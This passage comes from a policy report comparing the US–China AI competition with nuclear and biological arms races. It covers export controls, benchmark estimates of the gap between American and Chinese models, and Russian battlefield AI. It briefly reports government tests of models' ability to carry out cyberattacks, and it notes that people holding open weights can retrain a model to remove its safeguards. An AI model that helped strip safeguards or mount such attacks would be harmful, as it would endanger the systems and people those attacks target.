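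The American lead was also shorter than expected. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime Manhattan Project to build the bomb, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to catch up. In 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. Soviet scientists were working from a detailed description of the American design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Moscow.

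### Invention and diffusion

A lead might matter more in economic competition, where a country can use a new technology every day without starting a war. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) by comparing two theories. The older one holds that a country rises by inventing first and dominating a fast-growing new industry, known as a leading sector. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book, Wellisz (2024) recalls that many American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would overtake the United States this way.

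Ding's own theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, work in many industries and make other technologies more useful. He argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely through its economy gains the most, even if another country invented it. To test the two theories, he traces which technologies raised productivity in three industrial revolutions, when they did and which institutions helped.

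| Period | The leading-sector story | What Ding thinks mattered more | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | Britain dominated new industries such as cotton textiles | Britain spread iron machinery across many trades | Britain became the most productive economy |
| 1870–1914 | Germany led in chemicals | The United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts | The United States overtook Britain |
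| 1960–2000 | Japan led in consumer electronics and several kinds of chips | The United States spread computers through more of its economy | Japan did not overtake the United States |

Timing helps to distinguish the theories. In an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Ding gave the example of wrought iron. British ironmakers developed a process in the late 1700s that made it cheap, but iron goods were never a large share of British exports. The main effect on growth came only after about 1815, once precision machining and iron machinery had spread. Under a theory based on monopoly profits, the benefit should have come earlier and been concentrated in the iron industry.

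Ding attributes the successful spread of new technologies mainly to education that gives many people the relevant engineering skills. British mechanics' institutes, for example, held night lectures, and American universities later created computer science degrees. He also finds support for this link in statistics on software skills and computer use in a larger group of countries.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a roundtable in which several scholars criticise Ding's book. Daniel Drezner mainly objects that the theory explains the past but gives leaders little guidance, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove to be general-purpose. He adds that these technologies' benefits take decades to arrive, longer than most politicians can plan for, and that Ding says little about who wins and loses at home.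 Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen think Ding needs to specify in advance which kinds of training work, instead of inferring this from the countries that succeeded.

David Kang argues that Japan was too small to overtake the United States. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's output per person peaked at around 85 percent of the American level and its total output reached 71 percent, compared with about 65 percent for China today. These figures show that Japan was a serious rival, but they do not fully rebut Kang's argument, because Japan had about half as many people as the United States and would have needed roughly twice the output per person to match its total output.

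Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels research institute, that he does not claim to fully explain why Britain became a great power. His evidence concerns productivity, so it is little help in judging whether a lead in AI would win a war. It also comes from technologies that people took decades to learn to use. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be different because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If so, the lag between invention and benefit could shrink, and being first would matter more than it did with steam or electricity.

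Ding thinks the United States is well placed to lead in spreading AI. His theory therefore supports the advocates of out-building who want skills and adoption, and counts against those who mainly want to keep the newest models from China. He warns that excluding Chinese students would reduce America's supply of AI engineers.

### Racing a rival that had stopped

The Manhattan Project began partly because of a mistaken fear. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and refugee scientists reasonably worried that Hitler would get a bomb first. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time for the war, and had scaled back its work. The Allies did not know this until November 1944, when an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

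The Manhattan Project did not slow down after it became clear that Germany no longer posed a nuclear threat. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory for that reason, but almost nobody followed him. By then, many people had other reasons to finish the bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had already discussed using it against Japan, and the project had more than 100,000 workers and a budget that reached about $2 billion.

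The Manhattan Project's record on safety is mixed. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and a few other physicists needed very little time to check the physics and conclude that it would not.

Precautions that delayed production fared worse. The Hanford plant in Washington State extracted plutonium by dissolving used reactor fuel, which released radioactive iodine. That iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so waiting another 40 days before dissolving the fuel would have removed about 97 percent of it. In 1945 the operators shortened the wait because Los Alamos urgently needed plutonium. Hanford released roughly 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1951, most of it by the end of 1947, compared with about 15 curies from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant.

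The Soviet Union took greater risks while catching up. From 1949 its Mayak plant dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, which tens of thousands of people used for water. Secrecy and the absence of independent regulators also contributed to the harm in both countries. Operators of the American plant at Hanford later let fuel cool longer before processing it and installed filters, even as the rivalry with Moscow grew, so competition does not always prevent improvement. But both plants cut precautions when their governments most wanted plutonium, as the models of racing predict.

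### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. Over the next few years, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the claim that America was falling behind.

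The missile gap favoured the United States. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers. The true number was about four, and the United States already had several times as many.

The mistake lasted partly because of secrecy. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but he could not publish much of his evidence because it came from secret U-2 spy flights. Institutional interests also contributed, since the US Air Force, which would operate most of the new missiles, tended to give the highest estimates of the Soviet force.

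The missile race began with a mistaken estimate of Soviet strength, but it continued after better information corrected the estimate. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, yet the administration sped up missile production, and the United States eventually deployed 1,054 intercontinental missiles. In October 1961 American officials publicly revealed how far ahead the United States was. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year, partly to offset the American lead, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. AI developers and officials who warn of a rival's progress may have similar interests in being believed, although that does not make them wrong.

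### Bombers on alert

Fear of a surprise missile attack also led the United States to accept more risk of an accident. Bombers on the ground might not survive such an attack, so for most of the 1960s the Air Force kept about a dozen B-52s loaded with hydrogen bombs in the air at all times.

In January 1961 one of these aircraft broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs. One went through several of its arming steps. Parker Jones, a government weapons-safety engineer, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. In January 1966 another B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the B-52's four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. A third B-52 crashed in Greenland in January 1968, spreading plutonium on the ice, and the Air Force then ended the airborne patrols.

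The US Defense Department later listed 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. This is some evidence that the safety devices worked, but the Goldsboro case suggests that luck also helped. The Soviet Union published no comparable list.

The commanders who ordered the patrols considered safety, but they thought a Soviet attack was more dangerous than an accident. At the time, they were overestimating the number of Soviet missiles. Meanwhile, American engineers were improving the weapons, and from 1962 they fitted some with coded locks that prevented unauthorised use. Hatz describes a later study in which Ding examined attempts to share nuclear safety methods with Moscow and Beijing. Ding found that sharing complex methods required close technical cooperation and great trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive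 information about its weapons.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed to end the nuclear race before it had properly started. According to HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal reported in early 1946 that inspection alone could not provide security. The committee wanted an international authority to control uranium and run every dangerous activity, so that any national project would be an obvious violation.

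The financier Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. His version barred any country from vetoing punishments for violations. The United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, taking each step only after the matching international controls were in place, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history.

The Soviet Union wanted disarmament to come before controls. According to an American government document published by ICAAD, its counter-proposal would have banned the bomb, required states to destroy all stocks within three months of ratification, and kept the Security Council veto over any system of control. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs before it could be confident that nobody else was building one. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open itself to international control while the United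 States still had bombs.

Time reported that Baruch's refusal to compromise had displeased even the friendly governments of Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, and that only Australia and Brazil still backed his demand for an immediate decision. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted a report containing his proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the contemporary newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote had little effect because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes. The US Department of Energy considers the plan to have been dead by early 1947. The United States and the Soviet Union had both continued their atomic weapons programs throughout the talks, and the United States tested two bombs in the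 Pacific less than two months after Baruch's speech.

Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. If they are right, an AI agreement that freezes the leader's advantage could be rejected for the same reason. But Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he might have refused even a more generous offer. Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which they think became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

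### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which states began signing in April 1972, prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, having decided that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its own programme. In about 1973 it created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons in the wider Soviet programme.

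In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

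Some Soviet participants later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, neither side could disprove such suspicions, so even a sincere American decision to stop did little to reassure Moscow. States tried to add an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose defence and commercial secrets without catching determined cheats. Vaccine makers also use the equipment needed to grow pathogens for weapons, so inspectors would have had to judge how people intended to use it.

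### Missiles that inspectors could count

Nuclear arms control worked better because the treaties limited large objects that satellites could photograph and inspectors could count. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missile, and by 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them. American inspectors stayed outside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk for 13 years because it made a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled a banned missile's. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of developing a missile that broke it.

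New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads and 700 missiles and heavy bombers, according to *FACTBOX* (2026) from TASS, the Russian state news agency. The United States met the limits in September 2017 and Russia in February 2018. The treaty did not count stored warheads that either side could load onto missiles fairly quickly.

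The inspections stopped before the treaty ended. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to American inspectors, saying that sanctions and flight bans prevented its own inspectors from working in the United States. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 but promised to respect its limits on nuclear weapons. A January 2026 State Department report estimated that Russia had not significantly exceeded them, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*.

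New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to respect its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump never formally accepted. In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Trump called New START a "bad deal", and the State Department official Thomas DiNanno said a treaty with only one nuclear power was no longer appropriate. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said no agreement was possible without China. China refused to join, replying that its forces were far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

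Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported informal understanding between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months. Nuclear analyst Mackenzie Knight-Boyle warned in NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires* that without limits or inspections, each country might add hundreds of warheads for fear that the other was doing so. During the missile gap, a similar fear led to a real build-up even though the fear was mistaken.

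On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that their statement contained no steps towards limits, and that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. But Trump told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. The powers still disagree about who should act first, as they did in 1946.

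Inspections only partly explain why the nuclear treaties held longer than the biological weapons ban. Moscow accepted intrusive inspections when Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West, and Russia ended them when relations collapsed. Governments that admit inspectors are probably also more willing to comply. As Aschenbrenner pointed out, neither side had much to gain by hiding a few more warheads, but a government might gain a lot by hiding an AI project.

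### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Governments owned the nuclear programmes and were the only customers for bombs, even when private contractors ran the factories, so two presidents who agreed to stop making warheads could carry out the agreement by giving orders to their own agencies. Private companies build most frontier AI, and they have shareholders, customers and domestic rivals. To stop AI training, each president would also have to control companies that lose money by waiting.

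Nuclear technology has civilian uses, but warheads have almost none, so states can limit warheads without reducing their electricity supply. Banks and armies, however, often use the same AI models. Limiting those models would harm states more in peacetime, so they would have more reason to resist. In this respect AI is more like biology than nuclear technology, although the largest training runs need data centres that are much harder to hide than a laboratory.

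AI also spreads more easily than nuclear weapons after a theft. Fuchs gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but Soviet engineers still needed four years to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. Someone who steals an AI model's weights can run it as soon as they have enough chips. Hatz cites Toby Ord's argument, based on the Soviet spying, that even security as strict as Los Alamos's would leave an AI leader only slightly ahead, with very little time for safety research just before the critical point.

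Hatz argues that nuclear history is still useful despite such differences, because people can also learn from a nuclear policy's failure or from the reason it would not transfer to AI. Some researchers have adapted nuclear methods instead of copying them. Mauricio Baker, for example, thinks states could reduce the problems of checking compliance with an AI agreement to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, if they focused on chips and prepared the methods early.

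The hardest difference to work around may be that a nuclear test proves what a country can do, while no comparable signal would reveal a powerful AI model that its developer kept secret. Five days after the first Soviet explosion, an American aircraft collected radioactive dust over the Pacific, and Truman announced the result within weeks. Public tests of AI models could also mislead, because a model could score well and still fail at the tasks a government fears most. Without evidence like the photographs of 1961, leaders could miss a real lead or react to an imaginary one.

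## Measurements of who leads and what each side is building

Analysts estimate who leads in AI by comparing countries' chips, electricity, money and users, and by testing the models that developers release. On these measures, the United States leads in chips and investment, and China leads in electricity and factory automation. The best American models are between a few months and most of a year ahead of the best Chinese ones. Russia is far behind both countries except in using AI on the battlefield.

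### Chips, power and money

Kahl estimates that the United States had about five times as much high-end AI compute as China in late 2025. China also makes far fewer AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department's head of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, could make at most 200,000 that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Kessler was defending the controls when he gave that figure. Some private analysts put Huawei's output several times higher, partly because Huawei had stockpiled parts that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made without knowing who would use them.

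More compute does not guarantee a better model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 3, which it released in February 2025. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, which came out a month earlier. Grok 3 took almost 90 times as much computing, yet the two models score nearly the same on Epoch's index of capabilities, 138.7 for Grok 3 and 139.3 for R1. Compute still matters, because companies also need it to run experiments and serve customers.

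The table below compares other resources. The model counts come from Caixin Global's (2026) summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual collection of statistics. The other figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), Microsoft and national electricity statistics.

| Measure | United States | China | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
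| Notable AI models released, 2025 | 50 | 30 | AI Index |
| Share of the world's data-centre electricity use, 2024 | About 45% | About 25% | IEA |
| Electricity generated, 2024 | About 4,400 TWh | About 10,000 TWh | National statistics |
| Factory robots in use, 2024 | About 390,000 | About 2 million | IFR |
| Working-age people using generative AI, late 2025 | About 28% | About 16% | Microsoft |

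China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but its data centres use little more than half as much as American ones. China could power many more chips than it has, whereas American companies can buy chips faster than utilities can connect new data centres to the grid.

American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to the AI Index. The previous edition put 2024 investment at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. These figures exaggerate the gap between the two countries because they leave out much of what the Chinese state spends and what large companies spend from their own budgets. In February 2025, for example, Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

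Adoption is harder to measure. China's official internet survey found that 36.5 percent of the population, or 515 million people, used generative AI in June 2025. Microsoft's figure for China is less than half that. Microsoft relies partly on data from its own products, which fewer people use in China, while the official survey relies on people's reports of their own habits.

Military use is even harder to measure. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. China publishes no comparable figure, but researchers at Georgetown University found almost 3,000 AI-related contract notices from its armed forces for 2023 and 2024. Budgets and contracts show that both militaries are buying AI, but not whether it works in combat.

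### How analysts turn test scores into months

To estimate a gap in months, an analyst finds out when an American model first scored as well as a new Chinese one. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025, scored 145.1 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, so the Chinese model was almost seven months behind. But Epoch's margin of error for Kimi ran from 142.8 to 147.0. If Kimi's true score was at the top of that range, the first American model to match it would be xAI's Grok 4, from July, and the gap would be about four months.

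Using data on models released up to December 2025, Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap stayed between four and 14 months.

In May 2026, the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated a longer lag. CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. It used a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI calculates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. The method gives a model more credit for solving tasks that most others fail, and it lets CAISI combine different tests on one scale.

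DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on that scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so the American model's odds were about 14 times DeepSeek's. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving.

### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek's own published results implied a gap of only two months. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On CAISI's unpublished test, in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. A developer can prepare a model for public tests, sometimes by accident when the questions end up in its training data. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to be ahead,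 but it chose its tests before seeing the results, which made it harder to pick ones that favoured American models.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures a narrower skill, performance on cyber tasks. *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder (Clark, 2026), quoted its finding that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on these tasks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. It was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model must carry out many steps in the right order.

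Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed in July 2026 how much the type of task matters. It beat the best American models in a comparison of web-page coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described its release as resetting the race overnight. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, it outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

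A week later the British and American testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software into working attacks. The most capable models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated break-in at a company, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A Chinese model can therefore match its rivals at building websites and still be much worse at carrying out cyberattacks.

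Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The scale for its scores has an arbitrary starting point, so a percentage difference between two scores means little. Stanford's AI Index relied on such a percentage when it concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March 2026, as Business Today (2026) reported. If the leader had about 1,500 points, 2.7 percent would be 40 points, and voters would prefer its answer about 56 percent of the time. In May 2023 the gap was more than 300 points, according to Fortune (2026), and voters would have preferred the leader's answer about 85 percent of the time. Chinese models have clearly caught up at answering the questions that Arena's visitors ask, but many of those questions are too easy to separate the best models.

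The measured gap also depends on the date, because it shrinks when a Chinese company releases a model and grows again when an American one does. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that in early October, Bloomberg Intelligence found DeepSeek's newest model 3 percent behind Anthropic's best on the LiveBench benchmark. By late November, the leading American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' index and the leading Chinese model 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, which slightly lowered the Chinese scores.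 Tom's Hardware also cited an Epoch estimate that two recent models were six to seven months apart, and suggested that the gap could grow to nine.

In late 2026, China appears to be four to nine months behind the United States across a broad range of tasks, and further behind on some of the hardest. These estimates cover only released models, so the real gap is larger if American companies hold finished models back for longer than Chinese companies do.

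### What open-weight release does to a lead

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough chips can download, run and alter the models. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Once a model's weights are public, the developer's government cannot withdraw them or restrict them to allies. Any country that can afford the chips can run these models, so a lead over open models is also a lead over those countries, and it lasts only until the next release.

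This limits what a cautious American developer can achieve by holding back a dangerous model. If an open model with the same abilities appears four months later, defenders have gained four months to repair their software. That delay may be valuable, but it only postpones the danger, and the open model may have fewer protections. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and people who have a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

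### Chip controls from 2022 to 2025

American export controls are meant to keep China behind by limiting its compute. The October 2022 rules required a licence to sell chips to China if they exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. The rules also covered many chips made abroad with American technology and the machines that make advanced chips.

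Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that kept most of their processing power but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 of these chips. In October 2023 the Commerce Department replaced the limit on data exchange with one on performance density, a chip's processing power relative to its size. It also extended licensing requirements to more than 40 countries to stop resale (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023).

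Nvidia then made the H20. It has less than a sixth of the processing power of Nvidia's H200 but has fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chip. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

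These reversals reflect the disagreement over whether to sell China chips. Anyone who wants to limit China's compute should have worried much more about the H200 than the H20.

Smugglers also moved restricted AI chips into China. Outsiders know little about this trade, so estimates of its size are wide. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure.

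### The rule of 19 November 2026

Chinese companies could also get around the controls more simply by renting chips in other countries' data centres, notably in Southeast Asia, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that selling computing power was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

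The Biden administration had tried a broader solution in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled some model weights. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but took 18 months to replace it.

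The new rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. Bessent told CNBC that several federal agencies wanted to add Megaspeed to a list of companies suspected of smuggling American technology to China, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026). Jensen Huang, who had argued for looser controls, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days before BIS released the rule. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, which suggests that the Commerce Department did not want to write the rule.

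The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, with an exception for customers based in the United States.
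- Data centres that already serve such companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- The AI Diffusion Rule is formally gone, including its control on model weights.

Companies that rent computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt from the limit on remote access.

The limit is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, with linked data centres counted as one, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would need about five months to do the computing that Epoch estimates for DeepSeek-R1, and more than 50 years to match Epoch's rough estimate for Grok 4. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres. That would help it serve customers, but training one large model across sites that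 cannot share work would be very difficult.

The rule may face legal challenges. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access. This implies that BIS once doubted it had that power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that sales to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless every party is on a preapproved list.

### Whether the controls slowed China

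The best evidence that chip controls hurt Chinese AI developers comes from the developers themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Tom's Hardware relayed a Reuters report that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, had delayed releases because it had less access to such chips. Chinese companies have also rented a lot of computing abroad, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had enough at home.

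The wider gap of late November is weaker evidence, because it grew mainly as American companies released better models. Tom's Hardware linked it to the new restrictions, but these had been in force for only eight days, and existing providers still had until February 2027 to obtain licences. Developers had also trained the models compared months earlier.

American companies have also made it harder to copy their models. One way to copy a model is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, The Korea Times reported. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. If the accusation is true, it helps explain how Chinese developers achieved so much with so little compute. It also helps explain why they keep catching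 up without overtaking, since distillation depends on someone else building the stronger model first.

Critics such as Wright say the controls spurred China to build its own chip industry. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, and Robert Lea, who wrote the Bloomberg Intelligence report, credits part of China's progress to researchers' skill at making models run well on domestic hardware. But Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, so it would have sought self-sufficiency anyway. Because of the controls, Chinese companies could no longer count on buying from Nvidia, which gave them a reason to cooperate. The controls also denied Chinese chipmakers the best manufacturing equipment, which is one reason Huawei makes so few chips.

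The controls probably reduced the number of large experiments that Chinese developers could run between 2023 and 2026, and they may also give Nvidia a strong Chinese competitor in the 2030s. Chinese models still stayed within a year of American ones, though nobody can say how small the gap would have been without the controls.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Official Chinese plans emphasise putting AI to use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, health care and government. The plan aims for 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It sets no date for AGI and does not create a national project to build superintelligence.

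Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in "The most dangerous fiction", a 2026 book chapter, that the Chinese race to superintelligence is largely an American story. Rendall and colleagues add that some of the Americans who tell it probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose, and that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from policies aimed at beating China. This is a good reason to distrust the story, but it could still be true, so it has to be checked against what China does.

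China's conduct mostly supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, whereas a government sprinting to superintelligence would probably buy every advanced chip it could. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu also publish their best models, which such a government would probably keep secret.

Most of the contrary evidence comes from companies. Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. The state has also shown some concern for secrecy. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

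The same standard should apply to America and China. The US government does not run a superintelligence project either, and the claim that America is racing rests largely on what its companies say and spend. By that standard, some Chinese companies are racing too, though with much less compute.

Export controls also make China's intentions harder to infer. Chinese companies may concentrate on efficient models and practical uses because they prefer to, or because they cannot get enough chips for anything larger. If China obtained plenty of advanced chips, observers could tell which from whether its companies used them for a few enormous training runs or for serving customers. So far, the evidence suggests that the Chinese state is pursuing adoption and self-sufficiency, while several of its companies would like to build superintelligence but lack the means to try on an American scale.

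### Russia

Russia does not rank with the United States and China as a developer of frontier models. Its fastest supercomputer on the public Top500 list in 2025 was Yandex's Chervonenkis, which has 1,592 older-generation Nvidia A100 chips. Their combined processing power is about two thirds of what the November 2026 rule lets a Chinese company rent from one data centre without a licence. Russia may have larger undisclosed machines, but sanctions since 2022 have made it hard to buy chips in quantity. The new rule also covers Russia.

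Sber and Yandex, Russia's leading AI companies, build models that work well in Russian, but none of these models has ranked near the leading American or Chinese ones. Some Russian developers start from Chinese models, as T-Bank did when it built T-Pro 2.0 on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Because Chinese companies release their models openly, Russia can use models only months behind the frontier without training them, though it still needs chips to run them and depends on those companies to keep publishing.

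Russia is a serious competitor in battlefield AI. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own. It carried a small Nvidia computer made for robots and cameras, on a Chinese-made board. Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to Western parts in Russian weapons, but its engineers took the drone apart and published what they found. Ukrainian forces use similar technology. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that software that guides a drone through the last part of its flight could raise its chance of hitting a target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, because jamming no longer stops it.

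Limits on data centres would barely affect Russian drones, because their software runs on cheap chips that smugglers can carry in a suitcase. To improve that software, armies need combat footage, engineers near the front and factories that can change a design within weeks, and the war has given Russia all three.

### What a lead of some months is worth

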